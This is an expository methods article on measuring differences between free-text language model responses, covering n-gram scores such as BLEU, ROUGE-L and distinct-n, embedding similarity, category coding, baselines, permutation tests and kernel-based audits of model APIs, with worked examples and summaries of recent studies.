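# Measuring differences between free-text language model responses with embeddings, n-grams and category coding

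## What can differ between two answers, and why one measure is not enough

Language models usually answer in free text rather than by choosing from a list of options. Researchers often want to know whether two models answer the same questions differently. They may also want to know whether one model answers differently after further training or a change to its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question). To find out, they collect responses under each condition and compare them. A *response* is one free-text answer that a model gives to one prompt. A *condition* is one side of the comparison, such as a model, a system prompt or a training stage. Three families of measure are common: counts of shared word sequences, similarity between embeddings, and the coding of each response into a fixed set of categories. These measures can give quite different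 results on the same responses.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare because the researcher only has to count how often each option is chosen in each condition. Free-text responses rarely match character for character, even when they come from the same model and make the same point, so a test for identical strings would report a difference almost everywhere. Exact matching causes problems even with short answers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74. The mean correlation was 0.25 on four others, where models wrote their answers freely and a program looked for an exact match with a label. The likely cause was formatting, since HELM's prompts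 included worked examples and theirs did not.

### Four kinds of difference

Take the question "Should the city ban cars from its centre?" and three short responses to it:

- A: "the city should ban cars from its centre"
- B: "the city should not ban cars from its centre"
- C: "private vehicles do not belong downtown"

A disagrees with B, which differs from it by a single word, and agrees with C, which has no words in common with it. The only word that B and C share is "not", and they contradict each other. Whether A is closer to B or to C therefore depends on whether "close" means similar wording or the same position.

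Two answers can differ in at least four ways. *Wording* is the choice and order of words. *Form* covers length and layout, including whether a response uses headings or bullet points and how it opens and signs off. *Content* includes the topics a response raises and the reasons it gives. *Position* is the choice it expresses, here for or against the ban. Two models might both answer in favour of the ban, one in a paragraph about air quality and the other in a bulleted list about road deaths. Their answers would differ in wording, form and content, but not in position.

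Research on text generation has long distinguished what a text conveys from how it conveys it. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies to questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The replies in one set, such as "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", all conveyed the same message in different words. Another set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", which also differ in message.

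*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer division, sorting 25 text measures into semantic, lexical, syntactic, structural and stylistic groups. The researchers also asked people to rate 90 pairs of responses for overall similarity and then, separately, for similarity of meaning and of form. Meaning mattered more to the overall ratings, but form still mattered after controlling for meaning. None of the 25 measures records which side a response takes. This matters little for a prompt that asks for a poem, where there may be no side to take, but for the car question the measures would miss what the researcher probably most wants to know.

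A single similarity score does not show which of these aspects it reflects. In *C-STS*, Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) give the pair "A large green ball was bouncing on the street" and "I bought a small green avocado", which are alike in the colour of the object and unlike in its size. They describe an overall rating as a weighted sum of similarities on separate aspects, with weights that each annotator chooses but does not state. An annotator who considers only topic will call A and B nearly identical, while one who considers only position will call them opposites. Naming the aspect helps but does not remove every dispute. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated the C-STS validation set and found discrepancies on 55% of the items, which they traced partly to errors in the original labels and partly to unclearly defined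 aspects.

### Three families of measure

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a language model processes text), and a *bigram* is a run of two. "Should ban" is a bigram of A but not of B, where "not" comes between the two words. To compare two responses, a researcher lists the n-grams of each and works out how many they share. A common measure is *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that occur in either. It takes little computation, and anyone can check it by hand. By this measure, A is close to B and has nothing in common with C. That describes the wording correctly but is a very poor guide to which responses agree. In Tevet and Berant's experiment, n-gram measures also did poorly at telling sets with varied messages from sets with one message.

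Embeddings are meant to compare the meaning of texts rather than their wording. An *encoder* is a model that turns a text into a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. Its developers train it to place texts with related meanings close together, so it can place C near A although they share no word. Researchers usually measure closeness with *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, where 1 means the same direction; *cosine distance* is 1 minus that. Embeddings are hard to interpret, however. Each typically contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* that no single number has a meaning that a researcher could look up in advance.

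Relatedness can also depend mostly on topic. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used encoders to search for arguments on a stated side of a claim. On one test set, 39.7% of the arguments that an off-the-shelf Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved were about the right claim but took the wrong side. The task was search rather than comparing two answers, but the result is good reason to expect an encoder to give A and B similar embeddings.

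*Category coding*, or discretisation, means assigning each free-text response to one of a fixed set of options. The coder may be a person or an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels, groups or rates responses. Both use a *codebook*, a written list of categories with rules for assigning responses to them. A codebook with the options "ban", "no ban" and "unclear" puts A and C together and B apart, which is correct if the aim is to compare positions. The coding discards all other differences, so two responses that favour the ban for unrelated reasons get the same code. A response that would close the centre only on Sundays must still be assigned to one of the three options. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, makes the general point that sorting into subgroups loses resolution, because two members of one subgroup count as equally rare however much they differ.

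### Comparing conditions, scoring against a reference, measuring diversity

Much of the literature on these measures comes from other tasks that use the same formulas. BLEU, an n-gram score from machine translation, compares a system's output with a reference translation. It measures how good the output is, assuming the reference is right. The car question has no correct reference, and comparing two conditions doesn't require one. Even when a reference exists, two models can get the same score while failing on different items.

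Diversity is a property of one set of responses. Tevet and Berant turn any similarity measure into a diversity measure by averaging the similarity over all pairs within the set and flipping the sign. Comparing two conditions requires pairs with one response from each set, and the diversity within the sets does not determine the difference between them. If one model always gives response A and another always gives response B, neither set has any diversity, but the models take different positions every time. If both models give A half the time and B half the time, each set is as mixed as it can be on position, but the conditions do not differ. Qiu and colleagues found that differences within and between models mostly moved in opposite directions in five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. Distances between responses from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed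 significantly, while distances between different models rose on 14 of 21.

### Why agreement between different measures counts for more

*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) made using several measures its main recommendation to people who evaluate text generators, and asked them to report the correlation between those measures as well. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) borrow a distinction from educational testing between random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, and systematic error, which pushes the score the same way each time. Collecting more responses reduces the effect of random error but not of systematic error, since an encoder that places A next to B will do so every time. A second measure helps with systematic error if its own systematic errors have other causes.

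The classic statement of this reasoning is by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that a score on a test of personality or ability reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. They therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same trait agree when the methods differ. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. To check both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. Two measures of one trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods, and ideally more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

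One of their examples uses data from 1934, when schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty and other traits and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with courtesy on the association test. The low second correlation suggests that the first reflects how children rate their classmates much more than a link between courtesy and honesty. The ratings alone would have seemed to show that courteous children tend to be honest.

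Applying this to free text takes some care because the three families of measures don't all measure the same trait. Bigram overlap measures wording, while a ban/no-ban codebook measures position. If a new system prompt lowers the overlap but leaves the codes unchanged, both measures may be working correctly, because the prompt may have changed only the wording. Two measures should be expected to converge only when they bear on the same claim. For example, if the claim is that the new prompt leads the model to bring up different reasons, then responses from the two conditions should lie further apart in the embeddings than repeated responses from either condition, and a codebook of reasons should show a change in the share of responses that give each reason.

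When two measures both find a difference, how much the second adds to our confidence depends on why each might have been wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each gives a false alarm in one comparison out of ten. If the false alarms have unrelated causes, both measures will be wrong together in about one comparison out of a hundred. If they have the same cause, that will still happen in one out of ten, so the second measure adds no confidence.

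In their 2025 paper on an "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 language models fell into just two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested that description on 750 new responses from 15 models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They plotted the embeddings, examined how the variance spread over the dimensions, and ran three clustering algorithms. They found no sign that the responses fell into just two groups. But these analyses "share one instrument", as they put it, so a fault in the embeddings could have affected all of them.

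They therefore had a language model read each response and label what it compared time to, without using embeddings. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Sculptors and pickpockets were the next most common, followed by weavers at 13.6% and then rarer images. The labels and the clustering results both showed that "two clusters" was wrong, which was enough to reject the original description, but they agreed on little else. One clustering method found 22 to 41 groups per topic, while the labels showed one dominant image.

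### How independent the measures really are

Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows only that the measurement is repeatable, while agreement between two very different methods is evidence of validity. Two encoders with similar training are close to the first case. An n-gram count and a human coder are more independent, but they still work on the same text, so anything that changes the text can affect both.

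A longer response contains more distinct bigrams, gives the encoder more material to compress into one list of numbers, and gives the coder more passages in which to find a category. If one condition produces responses twice as long, all three measures may shift together even though the position and the main reason have not changed. Layout can have the same effect. Of the 750 responses to the time metaphor prompt, 132 offered several metaphors instead of one, and these were concentrated in 5 of the 15 models. Over all the responses, the labels gave an effective number of 6.23 images, meaning a spread as wide as that of 6.23 equally common ones. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, the figure was 1.86. Much of the apparent variety in content therefore came from a difference in form, and there is no reason to think an embedding would be unaffected by it.

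Two measures can also agree because they share a scoring method. Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks that used an LLM judge ranked models especially similarly. By the same logic, two codebooks are less independent than they look when the same judge applies both.

Campbell and Fiske advised varying the sources of data and the scoring procedures in such cases, as far as the subject allows. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) follows a version of this advice. It uses human ratings of model responses alongside counts of length, disclaimers and refusal markers, and it bars LLM judges from rating models from the judge's own provider. Where a shared cause remains, a researcher can test for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested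 whether length explained the extra variety they got from rewording prompts, since the new prompts changed the median length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original. They ruled length out because the wording that increased variety the most also produced the shortest responses.

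## Collecting responses and setting baselines

A developer who edits a system prompt may want to know whether the model now answers the car question differently. Comparing one response from before the edit with one from after it is not enough, because a language model picks each token partly at random, so two responses from before the edit would also differ. The developer needs several responses from each condition to check whether responses differ more between conditions than within them.

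### From the question to a set of responses

The researcher should first decide whether to study differences in wording, form, content or position. A study of position needs prompts on which a model can take a side. Layout interferes with measuring position, but a study of form needs it intact. Making this decision before collecting responses also removes the temptation to report whichever measure shows the largest difference.

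The choice of prompts affects how large a difference looks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses from each of 12 models to each of ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle. The variance in originality scores between models was 0.037 under the plain prompt and 0.112 under one that cast the model as the most creative person on the planet. The topic also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed 12 topics for metaphors in advance and found that metaphors about time, the topic of the original "Hivemind" example, were among the least varied. Researchers should choose prompts from the domain to which their conclusion will apply and fix them before seeing any responses.

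Researchers often collect ten responses per prompt. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, recommend this number because earlier work on pooling repeated answers found most of the gains within the first five to ten. That work looked at how stable and accurate a pooled answer is, not how widely answers vary. Haase and colleagues found that average originality settled quickly, but that capturing the full range of responses took 50 or more. An answer that a model gives 2% of the time will be missing from about four in five sets of ten.

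Adding prompts often helps more than adding responses per prompt. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), nine models answered 497 prompts five times each, and a judge scored how useful each response was. Differences between prompts accounted for 44% of the variance in scores, and overall differences between models for 7.4%. Another 24% came from models doing better or worse on particular prompts, and 25% from differences between repeated responses to the same prompt. With one response per prompt, a model's advantage on that prompt is about the same size as the noise around it. Averaging five responses cuts the variance of that noise to a fifth, but only more prompts can average out the variation between prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists temperature, model and scoring method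 as choices whose effects never average out within a design, and recommends reporting how the result changes when they change.

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used the same temperature on both sides of each comparison and showed that their test easily detects a change in temperature alone. Haase and colleagues left each model at its provider's default, because users get the models with those settings and because the same temperature affects different models differently. Both choices are defensible, but using the defaults means that a measured difference between models includes the effect of their default settings. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation that a baseline needs, and the hardware can still produce different outputs from the same prompt.

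Some settings are easy to overlook, such as the template that wraps a user's message. Gao and colleagues noticed from mismatched token counts that the standard template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date, while the commercial services they were testing apparently left it out. Providers also update models without notice, so it is safer to collect responses for both conditions over the same days.

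Researchers should decide how to handle refusals before calculating distances. A model that declines ten times in the same sentence shows no variation, which looks like perfect consistency. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats the spread as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers. Studies should report the share of refusals in each condition, and distances both with and without refusals. Leaving out unusable responses can change the size of an effect considerably. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts, the share of responses that their labelling model could not assign to an idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 39% to 18–20% of all responses, but only from 48% to 34–35% of those with a clear idea.

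Truncated replies cause a similar problem. If a length limit cuts off more replies in one condition, and replies tend to give their verdict in the last sentence, that condition will be missing more verdicts. The researcher can raise the limit and collect the replies again, or at least report how many hit the limit.

Removing markup such as headings and bullet points after collection is better than forbidding it in the prompt. When Haase and colleagues banned titles and colons in one prompt, the models complied almost perfectly but also converged on the same phrasings, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points.

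### Within-condition and between-condition distance

Any measure that compares two texts can supply the distances: 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, cosine distance, or simply 0 for the same category and 1 for different ones. The *within-condition distance* is the average distance between repeated responses to one prompt under the same condition. The *between-condition distance* is the average distance between responses to that prompt under two different conditions. The quantity of interest is the gap between them:

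gap = between-condition distance − ½ × (within-condition distance of A + within-condition distance of B)

With ten responses in each of two conditions, there are 45 pairs within each condition (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 100 pairs between conditions (10 × 10). These 190 distances come from only 20 responses. Each response is part of 19 distances, so one odd response shifts a tenth of all the distances. A significance test that treated the 100 between-condition distances as independent observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

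The formula needs both within-condition distances. Suppose that responses in condition A always favour the car ban, that those in condition B favour it half the time and oppose it half the time, and that the distance is 0 for the same position and 1 for opposite ones. In the long run, the within-condition distance is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the between-condition distance is 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. Subtracting only A's within-condition distance would give 0.5, and subtracting only B's would give 0.

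The test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares the similarities between conditions with those within the original condition only. If B were the original condition in this example, both sets would contain the same mix of values, so the test would have no difference to detect.

### The permutation test and resampling by prompt

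Even if the conditions do not differ, the gap in a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large it tends to be by chance. If the edit to the system prompt made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should produce gaps of about the same size. The steps are:

1. Calculate the gap for each prompt and average over prompts.
2. For each prompt, pool the 20 responses and randomly assign ten to each condition.
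3. Recalculate the average gap with the new labels. The distances stay the same, and only their grouping changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Add 1 to the number of shuffles whose gap was at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

If 7 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real gap, the p-value is (7 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.008. Rauba and colleagues recommend this procedure partly because it needs no further model calls, which are usually the main expense. They also explain that one must shuffle the responses, not the distances, because distances that share a response are correlated and therefore not interchangeable, even when the conditions are identical.

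Shuffling labels within each prompt keeps the topics balanced. If labels were shuffled across prompts, one condition might receive most of the responses about cars and the other most of those about school uniforms, and the difference in topic would dominate the measured gap. Very small samples also limit how low the p-value can go. With one prompt and three responses per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two conditions leaves the gap unchanged, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

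Rauba and colleagues tested their version on a healthcare question by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the responses significantly, while the comedian and conference reviewer roles did. The doctor role still had an effect size of 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the comedian, and without the shuffles a reader might have taken 0.22 for a real change. Testing many roles also raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for eight roles a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.006.

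The permutation test's result applies only to the prompts in the study. Resampling by prompt shows how much the average gap depends on which prompts the researcher chose. The researcher draws as many prompts as the study contains, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps all the responses to each drawn prompt and treats paraphrases of one question as a single unit. After a thousand or more resamples, the middle 95% of the average gaps form a 95% confidence interval.

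The choice of what to resample greatly affects the interval. Haase and colleagues resampled responses within each combination of model and prompt, and estimated that the prompt accounted for 36.43% of the variance in originality, with an interval from 35.82% to 37.14%, although they had only ten prompts. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* resampled prompts, and even with 497 prompts, its interval for the prompt's share ran from 37% to 50%. The two studies scored different things, but the narrow interval reflects only how the estimate would change with new responses to the same ten prompts, and ten other prompts might have given a very different figure.

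### Kernel tests on model outputs

Many companies sell access to open-weight models, and customers cannot see whether a company has compressed the model to save money or replaced it. Gao and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test for such changes. Their test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the average similarity within A plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between them. If similarity is 1 minus distance, this is twice the gap defined above. The similarity function is called the *kernel*, and the choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect.

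A simple kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token worked best. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, comparing characters instead of tokens. They found that 11 gave responses that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One service was about as far from its reference as Llama-3 8B was from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

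This kernel measures a crude aspect of wording, since one extra word at the start shifts everything after it. A significant result shows that the two sets of text differ, but not that they differ in content or quality. On a coding task, the statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. The same test can compare the positions that responses take if it uses a kernel that compares them. *AgentProv* (2026) first sorts each response into one of a fixed set of categories, then counts two responses as similar only if they answer the same prompt and fall into the same category. The statistic then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of category shares.

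Later work on auditing has concentrated on reducing cost and false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one paid response per prompt, which it ranks among many responses from a local copy of the model. Honest companies serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and a test against one reference can mistake any of these differences for a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore uses a pool of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each setting and sets the alarm threshold high enough to cover all of them.

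The wider definition of "no change" made substitutions harder to detect. With 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a company that sent one request in ten to the main substitute model. That version used only two responses per prompt, but a separate check with ten also detected nothing. *API-TAIL*'s own method scores how surprising each response is under the advertised model and counts the outliers. It detected the main substitutes with power between 0.33 and 1.00, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 honest services. But it requires the advertised model's weights, so it cannot compare two closed models.

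### Choosing a baseline

Showing that two conditions differ requires a baseline of response pairs that should count as the same. At a minimum, the baseline should include repeated responses from one condition, to rule out sampling noise as the explanation. With enough responses, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant, so this baseline does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

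In an extreme example from *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then again with his initials written "R.A." and almost nothing else changed. They collected 168,700 responses to each version. About 87.0% of the answers to one version and 94.8% to the other were "yes", and the p-value was practically zero. With ten responses to each, the expected difference would have been less than one answer.

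Their remedy uses paraphrases as the baseline. The user collects responses to several wordings that should be equivalent and measures how far the new condition lies from the *nearest* of them. Only a distance above a set threshold counts as a change. This rules out the possibility that the edit had no more effect than a harmless rewording. But each added paraphrase is another chance for a noisy estimate to land close to the new condition, so if the number of responses per wording stays the same, adding paraphrases makes real changes harder to detect. The researchers worked out the test only for yes/no answers, and it depends on the user's judgement of which wordings are equivalent.

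A simpler version compares ranges. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), three wordings of one prompt design changed the score by up to 13.3 percentage points. In all four combinations of model and study, the range across wordings was smaller than the range across four different designs. Without that check, a 10-point difference between two designs with one wording each would have been hard to interpret.

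Researchers who claim that responses are alike need the opposite kind of baseline, made up of pairs that should count as different. Responses to unrelated prompts are easy to collect, but their median cosine similarity was only about 0.11 in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, and almost any two answers to the same question will exceed that because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did, which is why they dispute 0.8 as a threshold for convergence. Only similarity above this second baseline suggests that responses share an idea as well as a prompt.

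Even this baseline consists of model responses, so it includes any style that the models share. Human answers to the same prompts would help to separate out that style. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the discrepancy between model and human writing with the discrepancy between two human samples. Human baselines have become difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use it, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

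### Rewording against resampling: the military crisis study

Researchers can also build a baseline by editing texts in known ways. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) did this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, an early attempt to measure how much free-text decisions vary. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what the president should do in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, whereas earlier studies had made models choose from a list of actions.

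The researchers ran 20 simulations per model, each producing 20 responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.0. They compared all 190 pairs of responses in each simulation with BERTScore, which uses contextual embeddings to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. Their inconsistency score is a within-condition distance, calculated as 1 minus the BERTScore, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.

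To interpret the scores, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write answers to general-knowledge questions and then alter them. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning, and all five models scored above that. One pair of GPT-4 responses scored 0.73. GPT-4 proposed going to the United Nations in both, but it withdrew a damaged destroyer in one and paid for automated defence systems in the other.

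The 0.25 cutoff is less reliable than it looks because it is based on edited texts, which keep most of the original's structure. Two responses written separately lack that shared structure, so they could recommend the same action and still score above 0.25. Pairs of independent responses that human readers judged to give the same advice would have been a better reference.

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and collected one response to each at temperature 0. The OpenAI models, the only ones in this part, were all more consistent across these versions than across repeated responses to one prompt at temperature 1.0. Rewording had about the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and a smaller effect for GPT-4. A second set of prompts had larger effects, comparable to temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, but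 few people would call those prompts equivalent, because they changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised. These results support a narrower claim than the study's best-known finding, stated in its abstract, that differences between equivalent prompts can produce more inconsistency than sampling does.

Newer studies suggest that the effect of changing a prompt depends on the model and the question. In Haase and colleagues' experiment, small variations in phrasing, order and spelling barely changed average originality compared with the plain prompt. Banning titles and colons also had little effect on average originality, but it made ideas more repetitive, so responses can change even when their average score does not.

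*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares the two sources of variation more directly. Four models answered five open-ended survey questions 200 times at temperature 1.0, using one fixed prompt, the same prompt with small changes to spacing and punctuation, or a paraphrase drawn at random from ten. With the fixed prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's answers about the most important problem were as varied as 3.5 equally common answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation raised this number to 3.9, and paraphrases raised it to 18.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number was above 100 with the fixed prompt, and paraphrasing slightly reduced it. Across all the models and questions, paraphrasing added the most variety where the fixed prompt had produced the least.

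Repeating one prompt can make a model's answers look far more consistent than they are. A within-condition distance near zero may mean only that one wording reliably produces one answer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* separates sampling variation from wording variation by running one wording with ten random seeds and, separately, 30 wordings at temperature 0. When that many runs are impractical, a researcher can still use the same few paraphrases in both conditions and check whether the difference between conditions appears with each paraphrase.

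## Measuring shared wording with n-grams

The gap between two conditions can be calculated from any distance between two responses, and n-gram overlap is one of the cheapest to compute. It takes four steps:

1. Normalise both texts, usually by lower-casing them and removing punctuation and markup.
2. Split them into words or tokens. Different models split text into tokens differently, so a researcher who works with tokens should use one tokeniser for both conditions.
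3. List the n-grams. A text of L words has L − n + 1 of them, counting repeats.
4. Compare the two lists.

Jaccard overlap ignores repeats and treats each list as a set:

Jaccard overlap = n-grams in both texts ÷ n-grams in either text

In the car example, A ("the city should ban cars from its centre") has 7 bigrams and B, which adds "not" before "ban", has 8. They share 6. The other three are "should ban" in A, and "should not" and "not ban" in B. That makes 9 different bigrams, so the overlap is 6/9, or 0.67. A and C ("private vehicles do not belong downtown") agree but share no bigrams, so their overlap is 0.

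C is an extreme case, since most paraphrases keep some of the original words. A fourth response, D, is more typical: "the city should keep cars out of its centre". D also supports the ban. It shares 3 of 12 bigrams with A, an overlap of 0.25, which is still well below B's score.

### BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU and ROUGE-L were designed to score a text against a reference. To compare two conditions, a researcher can use a response from one condition as the reference, without assuming that it is correct.

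Papineni et al. (2002) designed *BLEU* as a quick substitute for human judges of machine translation. It starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Repeating a word can inflate simple precision. The candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", because every word occurs there. BLEU therefore *clips* each n-gram's count at the number of times it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

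Very short candidates cause a different problem. "Of the" has perfect precision against any reference that contains that phrase, so BLEU applies a *brevity penalty* when the candidate is shorter than the reference. With c for the candidate's length, r for the reference's length and p₁ to p₄ for the clipped precisions of runs of one to four words, the usual formula is:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

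brevity penalty = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

With B as the reference, A's precisions are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5. The fourth root of their product is 0.69 and the brevity penalty is 0.88, which gives a BLEU score of 0.61. With the roles reversed, the score is 0.60. BLEU depends on which text is the reference, so a researcher who needs a symmetric distance can average the two directions.

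ROUGE-L, which Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE* for scoring summaries, does not require a fixed n. It uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, simplifies to:

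ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × length of the longest common subsequence ÷ total words in both texts

All 8 words of A occur in B in the same order, so their ROUGE-L F1 score is 2 × 8 ÷ 17, or 0.94. A and C again score 0. B and C, which contradict each other, score 0.13 because both contain "not". Some versions of ROUGE-L report only recall, which depends on which text is the reference, so the F1 version is better for comparing conditions.

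### Scores for a whole set

Jaccard overlap, BLEU and ROUGE-L each compare a pair of texts. Several other n-gram scores measure how repetitive a single set of responses is. Like any diversity measure, these scores do not show how much two conditions differ.

*Self-BLEU*, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Texygen*, is calculated by scoring each response with BLEU, using all the others as references, and averaging the scores. A higher value means less variety. The score also depends on how many responses the set contains, because each additional reference offers more n-grams to match. In Papineni and colleagues' data, one human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. Self-BLEU scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a version that avoids this problem by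 averaging over pairs of texts.

*Distinct-n* comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015):

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set ÷ total number of words in the set

A and B together have 9 different bigrams in 17 words, so their distinct-2 is 0.53. A and C have 12 in 14 words, or 0.86. A and C therefore look more diverse than A and B, even though A and C agree on the ban and A and B disagree. Some later studies divide by the total number of n-grams instead of words, which would raise these figures to 0.60 and 1.

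*Self-repetition* measures how often longer phrases recur across responses. For each 4-gram in a response, the researcher counts how many other responses contain it. The researcher then sums these counts, adds one, and takes the logarithm to get the response's score. The set's score is the average over responses.

A *compression ratio* measures repetition without listing n-grams at all. Programs such as gzip replace a string that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The researcher joins all the responses into one file, compresses it and calculates:

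compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

By this formula, a higher ratio means more repetition. Some researchers divide the other way round. *SPA* (2026), a study of synthetic training text, treats lower ratios as a sign of more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes the ratio one way in words and the other way in its formula, though its results fit the formula. Studies should state which size they divided by which. The order of the responses can also matter, because gzip misses a repeated phrase if the two copies are more than about 32 kilobytes apart, or roughly 5,000 words of English.

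*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared these scores on news summaries by six models. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other n-gram scores, so reporting all of them would add little. It correlated only weakly with self-BLEU and only moderately with self-repetition. The paper recommends reporting the compression ratio, self-BLEU and self-repetition, along with a compression ratio calculated on part-of-speech tags, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The part-of-speech ratio detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words change, and it separated human from model summaries more often than any other score tested.

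### What n-gram measures do well

An n-gram score is easy to trace back to the text. If a new system prompt lowers the bigram overlap, the researcher can list the bigrams that became more or less common and read the responses that contain them. The calculation uses no learned model, so it avoids that source of error and will give the same result years later if the researcher records the settings. Results that depend on a commercial encoder or LLM judge may become impossible to reproduce when the provider updates or withdraws the model.

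Computing time becomes a problem only for scores that compare every pair of texts in a large set, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out for self-BLEU. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated that such scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 training instructions, and reported only compression ratios and self-repetition instead. With ten responses per condition, the computing time is negligible.

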